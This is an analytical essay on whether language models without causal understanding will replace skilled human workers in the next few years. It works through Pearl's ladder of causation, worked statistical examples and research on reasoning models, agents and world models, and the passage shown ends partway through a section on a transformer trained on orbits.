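# Will AI systems that lack causal understanding replace skilled human work within the next few years?

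## The claim and the terms it depends on

Language models are the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to predict text, and companies now use them on work that used to need a lawyer, a programmer or an analyst. Economists, AI researchers and investors disagree about how far this will go and how fast. Some argue that a system trained to predict text learns which things occur together but not which things cause others. Skilled workers spend much of their time on questions about cause and effect, such as what happens if the client sues or the firm raises its prices, so on this view AI won't replace them for now.

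The technology analyst Richard Windsor argues in roughly this way in Mobile Europe's *GenAI’s missing link means it cannot reason*, and the account of what machines lack goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Written out, the argument has four lines:

1. Language models lack causal understanding. They cannot work out what would change if someone acted, or had acted, differently, including in cases they have not seen before.
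2. Skilled work requires causal understanding.
3. Developers will not make good the lack within the next few years.
4. So AI will not replace skilled workers in that time.

Critics object to different steps of the argument, and some deny premise 1. In a conversation with the researchers Emre Kıcıman and Amit Sharma in Microsoft's *AI Frontiers*, one of the two recalls expecting ChatGPT to fail on causal questions because it had learned only from observations. ChatGPT correctly answered that smoking causes lung cancer and that lung cancer does not cause smoking. This is weak evidence on its own, since many texts contain both answers.

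Other critics grant that the models fall short but deny premise 3, because they expect more training, or practice at acting and observing the results, to supply the ability soon. One objection to premise 2 is that much professional work consists of drafting, looking things up, checking and following known procedures, which a system that only matches patterns might manage. Pearl himself admitted in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* that nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems.

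Some people accept line 4 without relying on the lines above it. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that many jobs survive because firms buy a bundle of tasks together with someone to exercise authority and settle conflicts. The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) makes both kinds of argument. It claims that language models cannot do the part of office work that needs theory and causal understanding, and also that they are costly to run and companies take years to adopt them. Someone could reject the claim about causal understanding and still accept the claims about cost and adoption.

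The conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. Suppose models came to reason about causes as well as any accountant, but the law still required a human auditor to sign the accounts. Premise 1 would be false, but auditors would still have work. Evidence against a premise removes one reason for thinking that skilled jobs are safe, but doesn't affect the others.

### Correlation and cause in 200 patients

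In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) define causal inference as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions. They add that it needs assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

A hospital has 200 patients with the same disease, 100 severe cases and 100 mild. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. The recoveries are as follows.

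| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

The drug looks harmful in the bottom row, but in each of the rows above, it helps by ten percentage points. Most of the treated patients were badly ill to begin with and most of the untreated ones were not, so the overall comparison is largely between severe and mild cases. Severity is a confounder here because it influences both who gets the drug and who recovers, which makes the totals misleading on their own. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) reports that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but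 higher in China within every age group.

A health official deciding whether to buy the drug needs to know what would happen if everybody took it. Pearl's notation keeps that question apart from the one the bottom row answers. P(recovery | treated) is the share who recover among patients whom the doctors happened to treat, which is 58%. P(recovery | do(treated)) is the share who would recover if someone set the treatment from outside, for every patient, however ill. If severity is the only confounder, the second quantity comes from taking the recovery rate in each group and weighting it by that group's share of all patients, here one half each:

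P(recovery | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

P(recovery | do(untreated)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

The misleading 58% averages the same two recovery rates using the treated group's weights, 0.8 and 0.2. Treating everyone would raise recovery from 60% to 70%, whereas the raw totals suggest a loss of 14 points. Statisticians use the term "identification" for showing that the available data, under stated assumptions, are enough to compute a causal effect in this way.

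Those assumptions are not in the table. The same numbers could arise if the doctors had handed out the drug by lottery and "severe" and "mild" described the patients a week after they took it. In that case, the drug makes most patients' condition severe. Severity is part of how the drug acts, so the bottom row is the right comparison, and the drug leads to 14 fewer recoveries per hundred patients. No statistical test can tell these two cases apart, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so we need to know how the hospital works.

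### The ladder of causation

A structural causal model is a way of writing that knowledge down. It has one equation for each variable, saying what produces its value, plus background factors that the model leaves to chance. For the hospital, three equations are enough:

severity ← chance (half the patients are severe cases)

treatment ← the doctor's decision (yes for 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones)

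recovery ← severity, treatment and luck

Luck can be a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each patient. The patient recovers if the number is below the recovery rate for their group, such as 0.5 for treated severe cases or 0.4 for untreated severe cases. The arrows run one way because the dependence does. An intervention, do(treatment = yes), replaces the second equation with "treatment ← yes" and leaves the other two unchanged. This removes the link between severity and treatment, which was the source of the confusion.

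Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation.

| Level | Question about the hospital | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | How often do treated patients recover? | 58% |
| Intervention (doing) | How many would recover if everyone took the drug? | 70% |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | This severe patient took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? | 80% likely under the equations above |

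A treated severe patient recovers when her luck is below 0.5. Without the drug she would have needed luck below 0.4, so four in five of those who recovered would have done so anyway. Suppose instead that untreated severe patients recover when their luck is above 0.6. Still 40% of them recover, but now none of the treated severe patients who recovered would have done so without the drug. This could happen if the disease came in two varieties and the drug cured one while making the other worse. Every record the hospital could keep and every trial it could run would look the same under either rule, so even a perfect experiment can't show whether a particular treated patient who recovered would have done so without the drug.

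Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that data from one level of the hierarchy almost never settle the questions of a higher one. "Almost never" means that if a structural causal model is picked at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of an exception is zero. Their medical example is misleading in the opposite direction from the hospital's. Survival is 74% among patients who got the drug and 32% among those who did not, but giving the drug to everyone would cut survival from 40% to 25%. The drug looked helpful because physicians had been prescribing it for a symptom that indicates natural resistance to the disease.

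In causaLens' *Judea Pearl on the Future of AI*, Pearl gives a business example of the same difficulty. A company with complete records of its past prices and sales cannot tell from those records alone how raising prices today would affect revenue. Its managers may, for instance, have raised prices in the past mostly when demand was already strong.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn that the theorem does not make causal inference impossible. Observations combined with some knowledge of the mechanism can answer higher-level questions, as with the 70% figure for the hospital. The theorem also does not establish premise 1. It concerns what measurements of a system reveal about that system, while a language model learns from text, which can include the results of experiments. A model trained on a pharmacology textbook has been given many facts about interventions without running a trial. Pearl conceded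 in an interview with his co-author, Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that the restrictions of the ladder no longer hold when the data are text. He still thought that the ChatGPT of that year had no causal model. He said it could be coaxed into a correct answer about a prisoner before a firing squad, but a user who moved the same causal structure to a story about inoculations would have to start coaxing again.

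That objection is why premise 1 includes the phrase "cases they have not seen before". A system can easily repeat that a drug works. In this argument, causal understanding means the ability to figure out whether the drug will work at a new hospital.

### How language models learn, and what changed after 2023

Training starts with a very large collection of text. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections to make the token that came next more probable. This stage is called pre-training, and it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue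 a text but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In the chatbots of 2023, the rewards mostly reflected which answers people preferred. Those chatbots usually produced their answers word by word, with no working beforehand unless the user asked for it.

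Reasoning models learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or code with tests, and reward the attempts that end in a correct result. The models can also use more computing power on harder questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answered "a sugar cube" and then made up reasons why that fitted. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, then chose the coffee bean.

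An agent is a language model, now usually a reasoning model, connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. It makes a plan, takes a step, reads the result and continues, sometimes for a long time. An agent fixing a software bug will edit a file, run the tests, see which fail and edit the file again.

The Market Monetarist argues that very little has really changed, because the underlying network design dates from 2017, the model still predicts the next token, and the result is a kind of regression on a huge scale, with more data and better tuning than before. The point about the design is fair, but the description omits intervention and feedback, which bear most on causation. An agent that changes one line of code and reruns the tests has carried out an intervention and received its outcome. A model rewarded for working code has learned from the consequences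 of its own choices as well as from text written by other people.

Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning as a method of the ladder's middle level, intervention. Pearl, in the interview with Mackenzie, placed it lower, at "level one and three-fourths". He said that a program that has played many games of chess can learn that one move wins more often than another, but can't infer from this anything about a move it has never tried, or about the effect of doing two things together. Neither source discusses a further limit, which is that developers can let a model run millions of trials on code and mathematics but not on interest rates, juries or patients. Experiments are needed to show whether skill gained on the first kind of problem carries over to the second.

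### Tasks, jobs and replacement

"AI can do an accountant's work" might mean that AI can reconcile a ledger, or that a firm can manage without the accountant. A task is one piece of work. The American occupational database O*NET lists tasks in fine detail. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, used survey answers on 12,495 tasks to estimate how workers in each occupation divide their effort. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe production as a sequence of steps. A person can do each step by hand or with AI's help, or AI can do it unaided as part of an unbroken run of steps. Firms then bundle the steps into tasks and the tasks into jobs. A job is a bundle of tasks assigned to one person, who is also responsible for the result.

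Many studies measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. High exposure alone does not show whether the jobs will disappear. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) explain in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that this is because labour markets price jobs, not tasks. If an employer can cheaply split off the task that AI does well, the job shrinks. If splitting is expensive, the person stays and works with better tools. Radiology is the stock example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, according to notes on a talk by Garicano at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. The specialty is now among the best paid and is hiring at record rates, which the notes attribute to radiologists' other work, such as talking to patients, advising surgeons and deciding the hard cases.

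Replacement here means that fewer people work in a kind of skilled job because AI does the work. The occupation does not have to disappear, and no one has to be dismissed. If a law firm goes from ten junior lawyers to six because AI drafts the contracts, AI has replaced four lawyers, even if the firm simply did not fill positions when people left.

Under this definition, the four-line argument has a gap. Even if all three premises are true and every legal matter needs someone who understands causes, one partner might supply that understanding for work that used to occupy a partner and three associates. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that, in theory, bundling tasks can preserve the top job while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. To reach line 4, a defender of the argument has to add a premise, for instance that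 the routine work and the judgement cannot be separated, or that cheaper legal work would bring in enough new clients to keep the associates busy.

The word "because" in the definition also needs care. A fall in programmer hiring after 2022 is an association. Interest rates or earlier over-hiring could have caused it, just as severity explained the treated patients' poor results. To claim that AI replaced those programmers, we have to say how many would have had jobs without it, which is a counterfactual and therefore hard to establish.

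In this report, "the next few years" means roughly 2027 to 2031. Public statements use very different horizons, or none. In February 2026 Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told the Financial Times that most white-collar work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months, a period that ends in August 2027. The Market Monetarist's reply covers two years, and Windsor's "foreseeable future" has no end date. If Suleyman is wrong, that will settle very little about 2030. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress by then could plausibly have stalled, kept its recent pace or sped up dramatically.

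Timing within the window also matters, because employers take time to reorganise. The Market Monetarist estimates that online commerce took 15 to 20 years to go from novelty to habit. Employers may well adopt AI faster, but an ability that arrived only in 2030 could make premise 3 false and still leave most skilled workers in their jobs at the end of 2031.

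## The case that machines without causal understanding cannot take over skilled work

Windsor, who founded the research firm Radio Free Mobile, made his argument in 2024, after the Financial Times had reported that Meta and OpenAI expected their next models to reason. According to Mobile Europe, he starts from the premise that deep learning, which adjusts a many-layered network until its outputs fit the data, can learn but can't reason. Ordinary software, he says, can reason because a programmer has written the rules into it, but it can't learn. His example is the cheap pocket calculator, which beats a multi-billion-dollar language model at arithmetic because it contains the rules of arithmetic, while the language model has only statistics.

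On this view, language models find correlations but cannot tell which are causal, and they simulate reasoning well enough to impress people until someone tests them properly. Windsor concluded that hundreds of millions of jobs are safe for the foreseeable future. He saw one way machines might overcome these limits, which was to combine a language model with software that follows explicit rules. He thought this approach, called neuro-symbolic AI, would be an effective way to make machines reason, but said research on it had dwindled once everyone turned to language models.

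The argument conflates reasoning from rules with understanding causes. A calculator follows rules, so in Windsor's sense it reasons, but it can't help decide whether the hospital's drug works. It will compute 58% and 72% correctly, but someone still has to know that the comparison should take severity into account. A machine could therefore become very good at reasoning from rules and remain poor at understanding causes. The claim about causes needs a separate argument, and the best one comes from Pearl and his colleagues.

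### What observation alone cannot settle

The core of the theorem that Bareinboim and colleagues proved can be shown with two small models. Each has two visible variables, X and Y, which can be either 0 or 1.

Model A: X ← a fair coin; Y ← X

Model B: X ← a hidden fair coin; Y ← the same hidden coin

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| How often X and Y are both 0 | 50% | 50% |
| How often X and Y are both 1 | 50% | 50% |
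| How often X and Y differ | never | never |
| Chance that Y is 1 when X happens to be 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that Y is 1 after do(X = 1) | 1 | 0.5 |

After do(X = 1), Y must be 1 in model A because it still copies X. In model B, Y still follows the hidden coin, so it has a 50% chance of being 1 whatever value X is set to.

Any method that sees only pairs of X and Y receives the same input from both models, so it must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. More pairs or a larger network won't help. An experiment quickly distinguishes the models. If someone sets X to 1 ten times, model A gives Y = 1 every time, while model B has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so.

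*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same difficulty with real figures. Countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. In one model that fits the figures reasonably well, each extra unit of chocolate adds two units of laureates. In another, national wealth raises both and chocolate has no effect. If a government handed out free chocolate, the first model predicts more laureates and the second predicts no change. We reject the first model because of knowledge about chocolate that isn't in the figures.

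Language models learn by predicting text that other people wrote, and that text can supply the causal assumptions that passive observation lacks, as in the pharmacology textbook example. Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole". Because of it, they reject the view that the theorem limits language models to association and so refutes the idea that larger models trained on more data will eventually do everything. In their example, a researcher could work out whether altitude affects temperature or the reverse by applying statistical methods to readings from many mountain towns, or could read the answer on Wikipedia.

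The theorem also applies to people. An economist with only the price and sales records from Pearl's business example faces the same limit as a machine. If she keeps her job anyway, it must be because she can learn more, by running a trial or asking the managers why they changed prices, or because she brings sound assumptions from elsewhere. So the theorem supports premise 1 only if language models can't do these things, and no theorem about data can prove that they can't.

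### Pearl on what language models take from text

Pearl has partly changed his mind. Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that he said systems that learn only associations could not do, and that researchers had accomplished with causal modelling tools. In a later social media post, quoted by Zečević and colleagues, he called the large models "castles in the air". By 2023 he had conceded that models could learn causal information from text. He explained this to Mackenzie by comparing the models to people whose teachers cannot experiment and got their own knowledge from books. "You can learn a lot of causal information from books," he said. He still thought people differed from the models, because people are born with a causal template and keep updating it.

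Pearl's later statements mostly develop that thought. In *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, he points out that the people who wrote the training texts already had causal models of the world. Briglia's *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl* reports that he called the output "a salad of rumors". In *Turing Award Winner*, a conversation with Peterman, Pearl said that language models do not violate the restrictions of the ladder. The substance is the same as in 2023, although he said then that the restrictions no longer held for text. The models answer higher-level questions because doctors and reviewers have already interpreted the data, and the models take on those writers' biases too.

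Pearl also proposed a test to Peterman, in which a system would receive raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, run some experiments, and report what it could learn. He thinks that today's language models would fail without access to articles on the Internet. This is too strict as a test of skilled work, since an epidemiologist who had never read anything would also fail. Employers need someone who has read the textbooks and can handle a set of records that no textbook describes. A fairer test would let the system read the textbooks but withhold the answer.

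Like Windsor, Pearl would combine two kinds of system, but he is more specific about the rules. The causal part uses stated assumptions to determine which quantity would answer the question, and the learning part estimates that quantity from data. For the hospital, the causal part would determine that recovery rates must be adjusted for severity, and the learning part would estimate those rates from the records, which is harder when there are fifty relevant variables and few patients of each kind.

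Pearl told Peterman that he saw no impediment to such a combination reaching general intelligence. When Peterman suggested a fleet of robots that would run experiments and feed the results back to a language model, Pearl agreed that this could supply some of what was missing, though he still wanted to know how humans do it. He still doesn't think language models will reach general intelligence on their own, and he and Harris discussed why in a January interview, *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026). But premise 3 says that developers will not supply what is missing within a few years, and Pearl's theory doesn't imply that, because it describes what a machine would need and not how long it would take to build.

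### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues argue that a language model can pick up causal facts from text without understanding causation, and they call such a model a "causal parrot". The variables in a structural causal model (SCM) are usually quantities such as altitude and temperature. In what they call a meta SCM, the variables are themselves causal facts, such as whether altitude affects temperature or whether chocolate consumption affects the number of Nobel laureates. When people write about the world, these facts produce correlations in the text. For example, an answer that mentions altitude tends to follow a question about why mountaintops are cold. A language model that has learned those correlations will give the right causal answer by predicting text, which uses only association, the lowest level of the ladder of causation.

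The hypothesis explains why models are right on some causal questions and wrong on others, since their training text contains both true and false claims. The paper presents this as a conjecture and reports that its experiments favour it, though the models of the time were weak even at repeating causal claims from that text.

The paper's reason for denying understanding is less convincing. It suggests that learning from physical measurements is arguably what we mean by understanding, and that reading the article doesn't involve this. By that standard, most doctors don't understand most of the drugs they prescribe, because they have read about the trials rather than run them. The paper's own formal account is less strict, since it counts a model as causal with respect to a question if the model gives the right answer about the intervention, wherever it got the fact.

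Suppose a user invents three quantities with made-up names, describes how they affect one another, and asks what happens if someone fixes the value of the second. A model cannot answer by reciting text it has seen. If it answers such questions reliably, it has learned to work out the consequences of a described mechanism. The theorem does not rule this out, because the description supplies the causal assumptions. Pearl's inoculation example shows that in 2023 he expected models to be unable to do this.

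Pearl told Peterman that the number of possible causal questions grows so fast as variables are added that no system could fake competence by storing all the answers. A system that kept answering unfamiliar questions correctly would therefore have real competence. He thinks current models avoid this problem by taking their answers from the Internet. If he is right, the dispute is about how often they succeed on questions whose answers aren't there, which researchers can measure.

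Some philosophers draw larger conclusions from the same premise. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) relies on Pearl's views to argue that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. It then argues that understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them, so the models can't understand minds and therefore can't perform speech acts. If promising, advising and certifying are all speech acts, language models could not do much of what clients pay lawyers and auditors for. But the argument depends on the premise about causes, and Pearl's own remarks about books make that premise doubtful in its strong form.

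### The economist's version and Apple's puzzles

The Market Monetarist drew on econometrics to reach a similar position in 2026. It describes theory as a decision about what to include, what to leave out and how the variables relate, and argues that language models have no theory and only search for regularities. In its example, ChatGPT answers a question about why food prices are rising with something like an average Financial Times article. It says AI can do the first 90 to 95% of many office tasks, but that the value lies in the rest, which takes abstract thought.

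The essay is right that we need theory, since the hospital's table alone does not show whether to adjust for severity. But a language model has been trained on theories too, including those in the works by Milton Friedman and Ludwig von Mises that the essay cites. We don't yet know whether it can choose the right theory for a new case. The essay claims that it cannot "by definition", since a language model is built to reproduce the average. This misdescribes the method, because a language model picks one continuation instead of blending them all, and developers can reward it for unusual answers that turn out to be correct.

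The step from here to jobs has the same gap as the four-line argument. If AI did 90% of an analyst's work, one analyst could in principle do the remaining 10% of ten jobs. The essay does give a reason to keep the routine work with the rest, which is that junior analysts learn the trade through it. A junior sent to photocopy and bind presentations reads them and asks the economist what they mean. I expect this to matter to the profession, but a firm that doesn't hire the junior saves the salary today and faces the shortage of senior people years later, when it may hope to hire from a competitor.

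As evidence, the essay cites Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who has argued for over 25 years that neural networks cannot reason abstractly, and *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper Apple researchers published in June 2025. The paper tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves and eight need 255.

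Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* reports that Claude solved the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version, and that an OpenAI model did no better. A patient seven-year-old can learn the game, and a first-year computing student can write a program that solves it. The Market Monetarist adds that every model's accuracy fell to zero at high difficulty, and that giving the models the correct algorithm did not help. That last result is the most damaging, because the models then only had to follow instructions.

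Random slips in a long list of moves don't explain why models did so much worse with eight discs than with seven. Eight discs take about twice as many moves, so if slips were equally likely at every move, a model that solved seven discs 80% of the time should solve eight about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The actual drop was much steeper. Alex Lawsen raised other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply he wrote with Claude. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and models did well on the Tower of Hanoi when he asked for a program that generates the moves. Writing a program is a different task from listing the moves, but it is the one an employer would set.

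Neither side's result is much evidence about causal understanding, because the puzzle states every rule and the effect of every move, and a short program that understands nothing solves it perfectly. Apple tested whether a model can carry out a long procedure without tools, which matters in payroll or bookkeeping for other reasons. The Market Monetarist's question about washing a car is more relevant, though it is only one question. ChatGPT was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 150 metres away, and it recommended walking, which leaves the dirty car at home. Two readers tried the same question on Perplexity and Claude, and both systems answered that the car has to come too.

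The essay also argues that more training won't help, for three reasons: extra data improves the reproduction of familiar material more than the handling of new material, models do 30 to 40% worse when a task is spread over a conversation, and models trained on other models' output degenerate. The 30 to 40% figure comes from a May 2025 study of the models of that time, so it can't establish a permanent limit. Degeneration is a serious worry for developers who train on AI-written text without checking it. Developers also train reasoning models on the models' own output, but they reward the attempts that pass a check.

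### Windsor's predictions about GPT-5

Windsor was certain that GPT-5, Llama 3 and their successors would be as incapable of reasoning as earlier models, unless OpenAI used software to provide the reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus, in *GPT-5*, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", judging it against expectations. Solving problems that require long chains of reasoning and have no published answer is a stricter test of Windsor's prediction, and models like GPT-5 can do it. In 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI resolved an open problem in geometry, without special training in mathematics or added machinery for searching through proofs.

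Windsor could answer that this is still simulated reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) offers some evidence for a view like this. It describes a study in which removing half of a model's written reasoning steps barely hurt its performance, so the steps may not be what produces the answer. But a valid proof is valid however the model arrived at it. If simulated reasoning yields correct proofs, an employer has little reason to care that it is simulated, and "jobs are safe" does not follow from "cannot really reason."

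Windsor's 2024 argument needs revising even if he turns to his other defense, the exception for software. GPT-5 can call outside tools, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, and developers use programs to check answers when they train reasoning models. If this counts as combining a language model with rule-based software, the condition under which he thought jobs were safe no longer holds. If it doesn't count, a statistical system has done what he was certain it could not do.

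Geometry proofs don't test the claim about causes, because a proof follows from its assumptions. Nobody writing one has to work out how a patient would have fared without the drug or how customers will react to a higher price. A model could write many such proofs and still misread the hospital's table.

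## The case that models can acquire causal understanding and replace skilled workers soon

People who expect AI to replace professionals soon can accept everything Pearl and his colleagues have proved. They agree that correlations alone do not reveal causes, but they deny that language models learn only from correlations, because models read about experiments and agents carry them out. Proponents add that a system must have learned how its world works if it keeps performing well when conditions change. They also say that models now solve problems that sceptics expected to stay out of reach.

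### Learning to experiment from records

A medical student who reads a drug trial report may learn how to run a trial herself. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether an AI system could learn the method as well as the findings.

Suppose the training records show an expert who sets each variable of an unfamiliar system in turn, watches what happens to the others, and uses the results to reach a goal. A learner can copy this routine without understanding it, and running it on a new system produces experimental data about that system. With that data, the limits described by Pearl's ladder no longer prevent the learner from working out the effects of interventions. It only needs to have learned, from the expert's later moves, how to use such data.

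The main experiment had five variables, A to E, and a new causal structure in every round. A network learned by imitating an expert's moves and never acted during training. The researchers excluded from the training records every structure in which D affected E, even indirectly, although a confounder could still make the two correlate. They then tested the network on structures where changing D was the main way to change E. It had five moves to experiment and then had to make E as large as possible. It scored close to the maximum, whereas a network that had memorised which variables affected E in training would have ignored D. The trained network's choices matched the expert's much better than they matched four simpler strategies, such as following correlations or repeating whichever experimental move had given the highest E. In follow-up tests, the network needed to intervene in the new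 system, not just watch it.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features determined which object earned a reward. The model was not told which feature mattered, but it could change an object and see whether that object then earned a reward. In the four worked examples in its prompt, the relevant feature was always one of the same two, and in the test it was the third. The model succeeded with the new feature if the examples included explanations and written reasoning, and failed without them. This is weaker evidence than the five-variable result, because the researchers had selected examples that worked well and the model had only three possibilities to tell apart.

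Still, a causal parrot could not have passed the five-variable test, because the records contained no case of D affecting E. Pearl had conceded that people learn causal facts from books, and Lampinen and colleagues add that a learner can also acquire a way of finding out new ones. They acknowledge that the systems they tested were small and had no feedback loops, and that the network came with exactly the right number of inputs and outputs. A manager who wants to know why sales fell must first work out which possible causes to consider.

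They also expect systems that act during training to learn more than systems that only read. In the hospital example, if a program had picked the treatment at random, severity could not have influenced the choice as it did when the doctors decided, and the recovery rate among the treated would have been a fair estimate of P(recovery | do(treated)). Reinforcement learning supplies such data because the model tries different actions and the outcomes depend on what it did. Unlike a hospital treating a patient, a program working on software can also restore the same files and try another edit, which shows what would have happened in that very case.

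Developers want to extend such practice to places where real trials are slow or costly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions, so that the agent can practice in a simulation instead. The agent then learns the simulator's errors along with what it gets right. For example, a simulator trained on the hospital's raw records could teach an agent that the drug does harm.

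### What good decisions reveal about an agent

A system can learn about causes, but current models may not have done so. Some proponents try to infer from performance that they have, using a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The theorem concerns an agent that sees some facts about the world and makes a decision, with a payoff that depends on both the decision and the state of the world. Someone then intervenes on the world's variables and tells the agent what has changed, but does not let it retrain.

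If the agent still decides as well as possible after every intervention in a very large set, an observer who knows the payoffs can work out the causal structure of everything that affects the payoff from the agent's decisions. This includes which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. The theorem assumes that the decision does not alter the relevant parts of the world, and that no single decision is best in all circumstances. As with the theorem on the ladder of causation, the exceptions have probability zero.

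The proof looks for points at which the agent is indifferent between two decisions. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to operate on patients she has not examined. Operating brings one unit of benefit if the patient has an infection and does one unit of harm if not, while waiting is worth nothing either way. In a ward where the hospital has put every patient on an antibiotic, she waits. We then tell her that each patient comes from this ward with probability q, and otherwise from a group in which everyone is infected. She starts to operate once q drops below 0.625. At that point the two decisions must be worth the same, so if p is the infection rate in the ward,

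q(2p − 1) + (1 − q) = 0, which gives p = 0.2.

If similar questions about a ward without antibiotics give an infection rate of 0.6, we have learned from her decisions alone that the antibiotic cuts that rate by 40 percentage points.

Real agents make mistakes, and Richens and Everitt proved an approximate version of the result for them. If the doctor's decisions can be up to 0.1 units worse than the best one, her switching point may lie anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.69, and our estimate of the infection rate may fall anywhere between 11% and 27%. The fewer mistakes she makes, the more accurate the causal model we can recover. They also proved the converse, that an agent with a good causal model has what it needs to decide well after such changes.

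Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment with various effects and side effects. She can't experiment by making random decisions, so she has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms are related. The same goes for a medical AI meant to replace her. This example helps the sceptics as much as the proponents. It supports premise 2, that skilled work requires causal understanding, at least for work in which conditions change and mistakes have serious consequences. It rules out a machine that copes with all those changes but has learned only correlations.

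Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities that govern it never change. The agent receives goals with up to n steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. From its choices alone, an observer can then recover the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

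√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If an action works half the time, a faultless agent with 51-step goals reveals that probability to within 10 percentage points, and one with 5,001-step goals reveals it to within one point. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best agent on 51-step goals still reveals it to within 14 points.

The proof again relies on a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose an action works 30% of the time, and the agent must try it 100 times. The agent chooses whether to aim for more than r successes or for at most r. A competent agent chooses the first goal when r is small and switches to the second when r reaches about 30, so the switching point reveals the probability. In a simulated environment with 20 states, a simplified version of this procedure had a low average error even for agents that failed completely at some goals.

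Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that care only about the immediate result need no such world model. These agents need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. An agent that can reach many goals in one environment does not need to know which of two simultaneous features of that environment causes the other. It knows the effects of its own actions, which is knowledge of interventions, but it could still go wrong when the environment changes. Similarly, an accountant who can handle any request under the current tax code might not know what to do after a reform. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the world-model result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, as every professional does.

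Both theorems apply only to an agent that does well across a huge range of changes or goals, and nobody has shown that a language model does. A model that handles most changes to a contract but unpredictably misses some doesn't meet this condition. The theorems also don't show how an agent could get the causal knowledge they require. Training for good decisions won't produce that knowledge if the training data don't contain it.

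### Good predictions with the wrong forces

A network can predict very well without having learned the mechanism behind what it predicts. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to forecast their positions. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would learn something like Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the network design behind language models, on orbits from ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation.

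They then showed the network a sample of the true gravitational forces and trained it to predict the rest. This should be easy for a network that has learned the law of gravity, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them, but the predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula to describe the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems and found five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. In one, the force did not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

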